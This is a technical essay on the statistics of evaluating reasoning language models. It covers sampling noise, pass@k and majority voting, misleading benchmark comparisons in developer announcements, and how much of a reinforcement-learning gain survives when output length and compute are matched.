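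Other reported temperature effects are too small to trust. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that Grok-4.1 scored 5.2 points higher at moderate temperatures than at zero, but this is a difference of two problems out of 39. In *why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI reports that the differences were not statistically significant.

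Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation for open models, which many companies host. Some providers cut responses off before they reach the advertised output cap. gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three effort settings through one provider because that provider never received the correct setting.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Repeated runs can still be necessary with greedy decoding. It involves no random draws, but Verma's tests showed that the text can change between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can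 change which one is selected, and the rest of the response then changes too.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much accuracy and response length varied across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, all at temperature zero. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 points in a common 16-bit number format. The standard deviation of response length for the same question averaged about 9,200 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were zero. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, varied by only 1.7 points in the 16-bit format.

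Greedy decoding would hide uncertainty even if it were perfectly repeatable. If a model solves a question 60% of the time at its normal temperature, repeatable greedy decoding would score that question as solved on every run or failed on every run. Mu and colleagues found that one further training step was enough to change the result on such a question. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, because doing so can turn variation between responses into variation between questions. More runs would average out only the variation between responses.

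### The arithmetic of uncertainty

To reduce the effect of random variation, evaluators usually run the test several times and average the runs' scores. The result, avg@k for k runs, estimates pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Scoring only the most common answer from several runs measures majority-vote accuracy instead. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks.

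Averaging removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If xᵢ is the model's chance of solving question i, the variance of its average score is

Var(score) = (1/n) · ( Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K ),

where n is the number of questions and K the number of runs. The first term comes from the choice of questions, and the second from the model's varying responses. More runs shrink only the second.

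Suppose a model's probability x of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 30 questions, so its average score is 50%. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

| Runs | From responses | From questions | Total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 | ±18 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | ±11 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | ±10 |

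If the model averages 50%, the total error for one run is 9.1 points regardless of how much difficulty varies between questions. How much more runs help does depend on that variation. Ten runs would cut the error to 2.9 points if the model had a 50% chance of solving each question, but would not reduce it at all if the model always solved half the questions and never solved the rest.

The standard deviation between seeds measures only the response noise. That is enough if the evaluator cares only about these 30 questions. But evaluators usually use an AIME score as a measure of mathematical ability, and then the question noise counts too. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports seed variation but warns readers not to use it to judge whether two models differ.

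Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the question noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The evaluator calculates the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of the average difference. Suppose two models resemble the one above, and their chances of solving each question have a correlation of 0.9, as might be the case for a model before and after further training. With one run each, the difference between their scores would have to be about 21 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs each, 8 points would be enough, but an analysis that ignored the pairing would require 16. These thresholds are approximate because the standard formulas are less reliable with only 30 questions.

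*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that response noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. Averaging several runs therefore helps more when comparing models than in the single-model case shown in the table. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

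Randomness in training is a third source of noise when the claim is about a training method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training with different seeds, which changed the starting values and the order of the data. Scores varied between these runs by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Testing one trained model repeatedly cannot reveal this variation, so strong evidence for a method requires training several models with it.

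### The same settings or each model's best

An evaluator can run every model at the same temperature and top-p, or at the values that suit each model. Identical settings are simple to report and leave no room for favouritism, but they may suit one model better than another. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' list, developers tested most models at a temperature of 0.6, several at 0 and one at 0.4. The default temperatures of popular evaluation libraries range from 0 to 1, so using a default is no more neutral.

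Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each model separately and then keeping them fixed across tasks. They did this when retesting published RL methods and found much smaller gains than the original papers had reported.

Tuning one model more than another biases the comparison. Suppose two models are equally good, have the spread of difficulty above, and are unaffected by temperature. A researcher tries eleven temperatures for the new model, with ten runs at each, and reports the best average. The baseline gets ten runs at one temperature. The new model will appear about 3.7 points better on average, because the researcher picked the luckiest of eleven results. With single runs instead of ten, the advantage would be about 12 points.

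A separate tuning set removes this bias. The researcher chooses each model's temperature on other questions, such as those from an earlier year's contest, and then runs the test only at that temperature. Luck on the tuning questions does not carry over to the test. However, a more thorough search can still find a better setting, so every model should get the same list of candidate settings and the same number of tuning runs.

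The tuning questions don't have to be exactly as hard as the test questions. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature depended more on the number of attempts allowed than on the difficulty of the questions. They counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the temperatures that worked best with many attempts may not suit a test that averages the scores of single responses. The tuning runs should therefore use the same scoring rule as the test.

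Some developers do not let users set the temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 for every model, but OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only 1.0, and the documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists a fixed value. For a comparison of products, it is fairer to run each model at its developer's recommended settings than to run them all at 1.0 to match OpenAI's, because other developers may recommend a different temperature.

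## Scoring several attempts: pass@k, majority voting and best-of-n

There are four common ways to turn several responses per question into a score, and the results may be tens of points apart.

| Measure | What the evaluator grades | Who or what chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| avg@k | All k responses, each on its own | Nobody |
| pass@k | A correct response, if the k contain one | The answer key |
| maj@k, also written cons@k | The most common of the k answers | A count |
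| best-of-n | The response with the highest rating | A scoring rule or model |

Grading always requires the correct answer, but only pass@k also uses it to choose among the responses. A user can get the benefit of pass@k only if they have a way to check the responses, such as a set of tests for a program.

Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, and there is only one possible wrong answer. With three responses, the expected scores are:

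- avg@3 = 60%, the same as for a single response.
- maj@3 = 0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 64.8%, the chance that at least two of the three are right.
- pass@3 = 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, the chance that they are not all wrong.

Best-of-3 accuracy depends on the scorer. It is 60% if the scorer picks at random and 93.6% if the scorer picks a right response whenever there is one. A scorer that picked a wrong response whenever there was one would lower it to 21.6%, the chance that all three are right.

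Papers don't use these names consistently. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues use "best-of-n" for the result with a perfect scorer, which most papers call pass@n. A reader who sees "best-of-5" in a table therefore needs to check whether the scorer used the correct answers. The paper also reports "worst-of-n", the share of questions on which every response is right.

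### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k, evaluators usually draw n responses to each question, with n larger than k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. If 3 of 10 responses are right, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right response, and pass@5 is 91.7%.

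A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives only 83.2% here. It amounts to drawing five responses from the ten with replacement, so the same wrong response can come up twice. Its estimates are too low on average, while those of the first formula are correct on average.

Pass@k can be computed from only k responses per question, but the result is noisy because each question then counts as either 0 or 1. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME 2025 with three groups of seeds. Avg@4 was 33.3%, 35.0% and 34.2%, while pass@4 was 46.7%, 50.0% and 56.7%. Pooling the responses from all three groups and applying the formula would give a steadier pass@4 without generating any more responses.

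### When voting helps

Voting helped in the example because the right answer was the more common one. Now suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, again with one possible wrong answer. Its average is still 60%, but a majority vote over three attempts raises accuracy on the easy half to 97.2% and lowers it on the hard half to 21.6%. The overall score falls to 59.4%, and it keeps falling with more votes.

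| Responses per question | avg@k | maj@k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 59.4% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 54.9% | 98.0% |
| 25 | 60.0% | 50.9% | 100.0% |

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of model to explain why scores level off as votes are added. With two possible answers, the chance that the vote is right on a given question approaches 100% if the model is right more than half of the time and 0% if it is right less often. This takes few votes when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and many when it is right about half of the time. If each response has a 60% chance of being right, a vote over 25 responses is right only 85% of the time. The score on a whole benchmark therefore changes smoothly as votes are added, then settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common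 answer is the right one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, each wrong answer comes up only 5% of the time, and a large vote will almost always be correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so errors can be spread over many wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, they can fall on only three.

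OpenAI's results for o1 fit this pattern. Majority voting over 64 samples added almost 9 points to its score on AIME 2024, but only 0.7 on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered its score on the biology questions in that benchmark from 69.2% to 68.4%, but there are so few of them that this is a difference of less than one question. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation for o1's small overall gain, since GPT-4o gained 5.5 points from voting on the same benchmark. In any format, voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes on every attempt.

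### Voting against more elaborate methods

Majority voting is also a hard baseline to beat. By 2024, researchers had proposed many elaborate prompting methods but rarely checked whether the simpler baseline had used as much compute. Wang and colleagues gave voting the same budget as the competing methods, up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question.

Voting was compared with two other methods, multi-agent debate and Reflexion. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Six copies and three rounds took 18 queries. In Reflexion, a model criticises its answer and tries again. Ten attempts with nine critiques took 19 queries. The tests covered three mathematics datasets, one dataset of common-sense questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. At equal budgets, Reflexion came last, while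 voting regularly beat both methods on four of the five datasets and did about as well on HotpotQA.

The first round of a six-way debate is the same as six independent responses, so debate and voting can differ only from the seventh query on. After that, debate improved less per query than voting, and each query used more tokens because every copy of the model had to process the earlier discussion. The answers also became less varied from one round to the next. Wang and colleagues think the copies led each other to the same mistakes, whereas independent responses cannot influence each other.

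Tree-of-Thoughts, which branches into several partial solutions and has the model judge which ones to continue, was the exception. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 did far better with Tree-of-Thoughts than with voting, even at equal budgets. GPT-3.5 did considerably worse with it. Methods that rely on a model to judge its own work help only if the model judges well.

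These models predate the current kind of reasoning training, and a model trained to check its own work might make better use of debate or critique. Some later tests of critique are not comparable with voting. In Balachandran and colleagues' sequential set-up, the critic is given the correct answer and the model gets another try only when it was wrong, so the method uses the answer key in the same way as pass@k.

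Majority voting works poorly for computer programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Other ways of choosing among responses can still raise the score, as results from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, show. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result counts on each part of the problem. At the 2024 contest, a version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points by generating many programs per problem and choosing 50 using tests and a learned scoring function. OpenAI estimates that choosing 50 at random would have scored 156. When the model was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, but this relied on the contest's grader to identify the best programs.

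*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) compares several selection methods on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs for each part of each problem. The researchers ran the programs on 100 generated test inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. In their own method, GenCluster, the model then compared programs from different groups in pairs, and the researchers submitted programs from the groups with the most wins.

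| How the 50 submissions were chosen | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning trace | 277 |
| At random | 300 |
| From the largest groups | 300 |
| From the groups whose outputs were most common | 314 |
| GenCluster's paired comparisons | 447 |

The last result was good enough for a gold medal. Counting outputs, the nearest equivalent of a majority vote, scored only 14 points more than random choice, presumably because most of the programs for the hard parts were wrong. GenCluster needs extra model calls for its comparisons, so the methods were not tested at equal compute. However, using those calls to generate more programs would not have helped random selection, because 50 random picks from a larger pool are no better than 50 from a smaller one. With GenCluster, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 5,000 raised the score from 332 to 447.

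### Three announcements that mixed the measures

OpenAI's announcement of o1 states how each AIME score was obtained, and its bar chart marks single-response accuracy and voting separately. It is less careful in its opening claim that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States. The text later ties this rank to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which came from re-ranking 1,000 responses. With one response, o1 averaged 11.1. The GPT-4o figures are also slightly inconsistent. The text gives 12%, while the appendix lists 9.3% for one response and 13.4% for a vote of 64. Comparing GPT-4o's 12% with o1's 93% therefore mixes the difference between the models with a difference in protocol. With one response each, the gap is 65 percentage points.

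In January 2025, the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported two scores for R1-Zero on AIME 2024. One was a single-response score of 71.0%, which is lower than the 77.9% in the later version of the paper.

| Model | One response | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (September 2024) | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% |

R1-Zero scores 3.4 points below o1 in the first column and 3.4 points above it in the second. Each difference amounts to one question out of 30, so neither is evidence that one model is better. DeepSeek says that voting takes R1-Zero past o1. R1-Zero's score with voting is higher than o1's score in either column, but only the comparison with 83.3% uses the same scoring method for both models.

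Two later papers misreport the 86.7% figure. Ye, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek in Healthcare*, a survey for medical readers, credit DeepSeek-R1 with 86.7% accuracy on AIME 2024 and call it often on par with OpenAI's models. The figure belongs to a different model and a different measure; R1 itself scored 79.8% with one response. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) presents the rise to 86.7% as the result of a change to the reinforcement learning, with "majority voting" in brackets, but voting takes place after training and does not change the model.

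A month later, a chart caused a public dispute. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, and labelled the score cons@64. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collects the scores involved in the dispute.

| Model | One response | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | Not given |

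An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its own voting scores with a single-response score for o3-mini. With one response each, o3-mini was ahead of both Grok models. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only copied OpenAI's way of presenting results. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI's chart showed o3-mini with one response beating the older o1 with a vote over 64. OpenAI had handicapped the model it was promoting, which made its claim stronger, while xAI had handicapped the competitor.

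The dispute is weak evidence of which model was better overall. O3-mini led Grok 3 mini by 4.6 points, equivalent to fewer than two questions. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench without the extra compute, so xAI could have made a decent case with single responses.

Developers can avoid such confusion by giving the parallel mode its own name. In July 2025, Scientific American reported that the regular Grok 4 cost $30 a month and that SuperGrok Heavy, a package with multiple agents, cost $300. With a separate name, readers can at least see that a score belongs to a different and more expensive system.

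Another is to label every row. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a base model from November 2026, does this in its table of reasoning results. The model scored 96.7% on AIME 2026, but this is pass@32, so it means that at least one of 32 responses was right on 29 of the 30 problems. For recent LiveCodeBench problems, the table has two rows:

| Measure | AliceAI | Qwen3.5-35B | Nemotron-3-Super |
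|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60.4% | 51.9% | 34.7% |
| pass@8 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 59.8% |

AliceAI leads Qwen3.5 by 8.5 points with one attempt but by only 0.8 with eight, so reporting just one of these results would suggest either a clear lead or a near tie.

### Does RL teach a model anything new?

To study what RL adds to a base model, researchers compare the pass@k of the base and RL-trained models and check whether the gap closes at large k. If the base model already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, RL may only make that solution more frequent, but if it never solves the problem, RL must have added something.

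Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review this work in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first point out that papers often report pass@k for the RL-trained model but only pass@1 or pass@5 for the base model, which credits RL with gains that come from extra attempts. They recommend using the same k for both models and plotting the whole curve. They also list avg@64 among the multi-sample scores that can distort a comparison, but avg@64 doesn't inflate results in this way, because averaging 64 graded responses makes a score steadier without raising its expected value.

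Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison at equal k. According to Tu and colleagues' summary, the advantage of RL-trained models often shrank when the base models were given as many attempts. With enough attempts, the base model can even overtake. In an invented example, the base model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 1%. The base model overtakes at large k because it is more likely to solve the harder problems at least once.

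| Attempts | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 81.7% |

RL has more than doubled the score with one attempt, which is what most users care about. It has also made rare solutions rarer, and the score with many attempts depends on them. On this view, RL makes the model more reliable at what it can already do.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Five random guesses at a question with four options, as in GPQA, include the right one 76.3% of the time. Balachandran and colleagues gave four conventional models, including GPT-4o, five attempts at each GPQA question, and at least one attempt was right on 74.2% to 75.8% of them. The best reasoning model averaged 77.7% with one attempt. They conclude that a conventional model that learned to pick its best response would come close to the reasoning model, but scores that guessing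 could produce are no evidence of hidden ability. On 3SAT logic puzzles, where guessing is much harder, the conventional models' pass@5 ranged from 25.7% to 56.8%, while OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 96.1%.

AIME answers are harder to guess, but guessing can still succeed over many attempts. With 1,000 possible answers, random guessing has a 50% chance of success after about 700 attempts, and a model that has worked out roughly how large the answer should be needs far fewer. One remedy is CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if its reasoning is valid and its answer is correct. Tu and colleagues report that gains from RL often look larger on this measure. They add that this occurs in settings where training rewarded the reasoning process itself, and that valid written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

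The main evidence that RL can add abilities comes from ProRL, a method that continues RL for much longer than usual, limits how far the model drifts from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference. According to Tu and colleagues, it produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, and the gains were largest where the base model had struggled most. But sampling cannot prove that a solution is out of reach. A base model that fails 1,000 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The difference between a very rare solution and an impossible one may not matter in practice, since nobody wants to pay for thousands of attempts at each question.

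Tu and colleagues also cite work by He and colleagues on theorem proving, where lucky guesses matter little because the model has to produce a whole proof. In that work, GRPO tended to reinforce solutions that were already likely. Adding a reward for unlikely correct solutions, together with more training, improved the results with many samples. Whether RL narrows or broadens a model's range may therefore depend on the reward.

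Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for narrowing in four trained models and reported no consistent sign of it. The table shows each model's change from its baseline in percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, a problem set from another mathematics contest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
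| II-Thought | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| S1.1-7B | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

The results are more mixed. S1.1-7B, which gained by far the most at pass@10, was trained to imitate worked solutions, not with RL. The three RL-trained models gained an average of 3.2 points at pass@1, 0 at pass@5 and 0.2 at pass@10. DeepScaleR on AMC 2023 and II-Thought on AIME 2024 both gained at pass@1 and lost at pass@10, which contradicts Hochlehnert and colleagues' claim that pass@k fell only where pass@1 also fell.

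On average, then, these models became more reliable but solved about as many problems within ten attempts as before. However, the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, so most of the individual differences are within the noise. Gaps also tend to close at high k because no model can score more than 100%. And ten attempts are too few to test claims about what happens after hundreds.

### Equal k is not equal compute

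Two models compared at the same k get the same number of attempts but can use different numbers of tokens. Balachandran and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens, so at equal k it gets at least five times the compute. The problem is worst when comparing a model before and after RL, because RL often lengthens its answers.

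If RL made answers ten times as long in the invented example, one response from the trained model would use as much compute as ten from the original. At equal compute, the trained model would then score 45.5% and the original 58.8%, which reverses the result at pass@1.

However, the 58.8% is a pass@10 score, and a user who can't check answers would have to rely on majority voting instead. On the half of the problems that the original model solves 2% of the time, a vote of ten will nearly always fail, so the voting score can hardly exceed 50%. On the other half, where the model is right 40% of the time, the outcome depends on its mistakes. If they are spread over many different answers, voting will usually find the right one, and the original model could score slightly above 45.5%. If they are all the same wrong answer, the model will score lower with voting than with a single response.

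A comparison at equal compute therefore has to fix the selection rule as well as the budget. The evaluator can draw a pool of responses from each model, record their lengths, and plot pass@k or maj@k against the average total number of tokens in k responses. For best-of-n, the total should also include the scorer's tokens. When users have a checker, such as reliable tests for a program, the comparison should use pass@k. Otherwise it should use voting or a scorer without access to the answer key.

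## How much of a reinforcement-learning gain survives matched settings

Suppose a base model averages 2,000 tokens per response and scores 30% on a benchmark. After RL, it averages 8,000 tokens and scores 50%. To find out how much of the 20-point gain comes from the longer responses, an evaluator tests both versions at both lengths and gets these (invented) results:

| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
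|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 36% |
| RL model | 33% | 50% |

### Two ways to split the gain

Lengthening the base model's responses before training adds 6 points, and training then adds 14. If training comes first, it adds only 3 points, and lengthening then adds 17. Length therefore accounts for 6 or 17 of the 20 points gained (30% or 85%), depending on the order.

In symbols, let B and R be the score curves of the base and RL models, and L_B and L_R their usual lengths. The gain is then

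R(L_R) − B(L_B) = [B(L_R) − B(L_B)] + [R(L_R) − B(L_R)]

or, just as correctly,

R(L_R) − B(L_B) = [R(L_R) − R(L_B)] + [R(L_B) − B(L_B)].

The first bracket in each line is the part due to length, measured along the base model's curve in the first line and along the RL model's curve in the second.

Neither figure is the true share, because 11 of the 20 points require both changes. The base model gains little from 6,000 more tokens, and the RL model can use little of what it has learned within 2,000. The first calculation attributes the 11 points to training, and the second attributes them to length. Averaging the two gives 11.5 points for length, but splitting the shared points equally is only a convention. It is more informative to report 3 points from training alone, 6 from length alone and 11 from the combination.

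The split also depends on how the evaluator uses the base model's extra tokens. Adding "Wait" until a response reaches 8,000 tokens may help very little. A majority vote over four responses of 2,000 tokens might bring the base model to 40%, and the extra tokens alone would then account for 10 points instead of 6.

### Estimates for commercial models

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Toby Ord split a commercial model's gain this way. He used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the RL model and assumed that it started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Epoch AI's data, he drew a line through 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and extended it to the length of 3.5's answers. He estimated what training added at equal length as the gap between the line and 3.5's actual score, and credited the rest of the gain to longer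 reasoning.

| Benchmark | Training at equal length | Longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This is the second of the two calculations, which gives 17 points in the invented example. It attributes a larger share of the gain to length than the first calculation does whenever the RL model makes better use of extra tokens than its starting model. The first calculation would require 3.5's score with about 30 times as many tokens, and Ord did not have that score. If 3.5 could have gained 10 points on MATH from the extra tokens, length would account for 10 of the 34 points instead of 28.

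Ord writes that RL teaches the model to use much longer reasoning productively, so even the points he credits to length depend on training. If his assumption about the starting model is right, his figures still show that most of the gain disappears when 3.7 has to answer as briefly as 3.5 did.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had found a roughly even split between training and extended reasoning for the same two models. It measured gains by how much more training compute a conventional model would need to reach the same score. That was about ten times as much for 3.7 with extended reasoning, and the step from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended reasoning covered about half of that on a logarithmic scale. However, Epoch AI notes that 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended reasoning off. That alone would be worth 9 to 14 points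 on a curve that rises 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is roughly the slope Ord found for 3.7 on Mock AIME. Some of the half that Epoch AI credits to training therefore comes from longer output.

The results differ for later models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads from OpenAI's charts that o3 needs about a third of o1's tokens for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third of o3's. On a curve with the slope above, using a third of the tokens corresponds to a gain of about 14 points at equal length. Because the curves are roughly parallel, both calculations give about the same split. But OpenAI may have changed much more than RL between these models, so the 14 points can't be attributed to RL alone.

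### Comparisons at equal length

Developers don't have to guess at the starting model, because they have the versions from before and after RL. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) plots scores on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, against output length for one version from before RL and three from different stages of RL. At similar lengths, the RL versions score higher, and they keep improving at reasoning budgets where the pre-RL version has levelled off. Part of the gain therefore came from training alone, and part came from training and longer output together.

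Beam's training rewarded short solutions and varied the effort setting, so the model trained on responses of many lengths. A model that RL has trained only on long responses might do worse when its responses must be short. *Beam Model Technical Report* is therefore good evidence that RL can make a model use tokens more efficiently, but not that it usually does.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares 20 released RL models, most with 7 billion parameters or fewer, with the reasoning models they were trained from. RL shortened reasoning when training used a low output cap and lengthened it when the cap was high. Models whose reasoning got shorter finished more often within a given cap, and those whose reasoning got longer finished less often.

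With 64,000 tokens, the starting models overtook the RL models on problems where the RL models had done better with 4,000, and closed most of the gap on problems chosen in the same way at 8,000. Because the problems were chosen for the RL models' success on them, some of the RL models' lead would disappear in any rerun, but this cannot explain why the starting models came out ahead on the first set. The RL models' advantage under a low cap came largely from a better ability to finish within it, rather than from better reasoning.

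*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares two RL methods, GRPO and the new RLTT, on looped language models, which run the same layers several times for each token. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the RLTT model scored 78.4% on MATH-500, while the GRPO model's accuracy dropped sharply. The gap narrowed as the limit rose, but RLTT still led at 4,096 tokens, twice the length used in training. Here too, the short limit exaggerates how much better RLTT's reasoning is but doesn't account for its whole lead.

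*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) separates finishing from reasoning by breaking accuracy per token into three quantities: the share of responses that finish, the share of finished responses that are right, and the number of tokens. Evaluators can observe all three even in closed models. If RL raises only the share of responses that finish, a higher token cap might have produced the same gain.

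### What a few borrowed tokens can do

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment on where an RL gain comes from. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and an output cap of 8,192 tokens. RL raised the average score from 10.0% to 19.3% and doubled the average response length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens.

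They then sampled responses from the base model, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models ranked different next tokens first. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the score rose to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. These substitutions also produced most of the increase in length, raising the average to 6,217 tokens.

Several simpler interventions did much worse:

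| Intervention on the base model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start every response with "Alright", as the RL model does | 13.2% |
| The same, plus the base model's own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Force "Wait" when a new heading follows a formula | 4.5% |
| Force "Wait" whenever it is among the five likeliest tokens | 6.3% |

The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. But when the software forced the word into the base model's responses six or more times, all 282 of those responses were wrong. Evidently, a model can't just write more reflective words; it also has to write them at the right moments and follow them with useful work. Most of the borrowed tokens were also ordinary words rather than reflective ones.

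The experiment did not compare the models at equal length, but its results allow a rough comparison at equal compute. A majority vote over 16 base-model responses averages 16.7% over the four years of problems, slightly below a single response from the RL model, and uses about 52,000 tokens per problem, eight times as many. With an answer key to pick out correct responses, the base model needs about four attempts, or 13,000 tokens, to match one RL response.

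For this pair of models, the base model could not have achieved the same gain by spending the same tokens on more attempts. The cap may have reduced the measured gain, since an average of 6,504 tokens suggests that it cut off a fair number of the RL model's responses. But both models are small, and the base model had not learned to reason at length. *What Outcome RL Buys* found that a starting model that already reasons well gains more from extra tokens.

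### Retesting published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published RL models on the same type of processor with the same software, tuned the sampling settings to each model, and capped most models at 32,768 tokens. They used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the other benchmarks. The table gives averages and standard deviations across seeds for models trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill.

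| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| L1-Exact | 24.4 ± 3.3 | 22.3 ± 4.2 | 86.6 ± 0.8 |
| L1-Max | 27.7 ± 4.2 | 21.0 ± 5.0 | 84.7 ± 0.1 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
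| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved significantly across benchmarks. It gained about 8 points on each of the two AIME contests. They describe the gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL as modest and find no significant gain for the other models. The two L1 models are a special case because they were trained more to control length than to raise accuracy.

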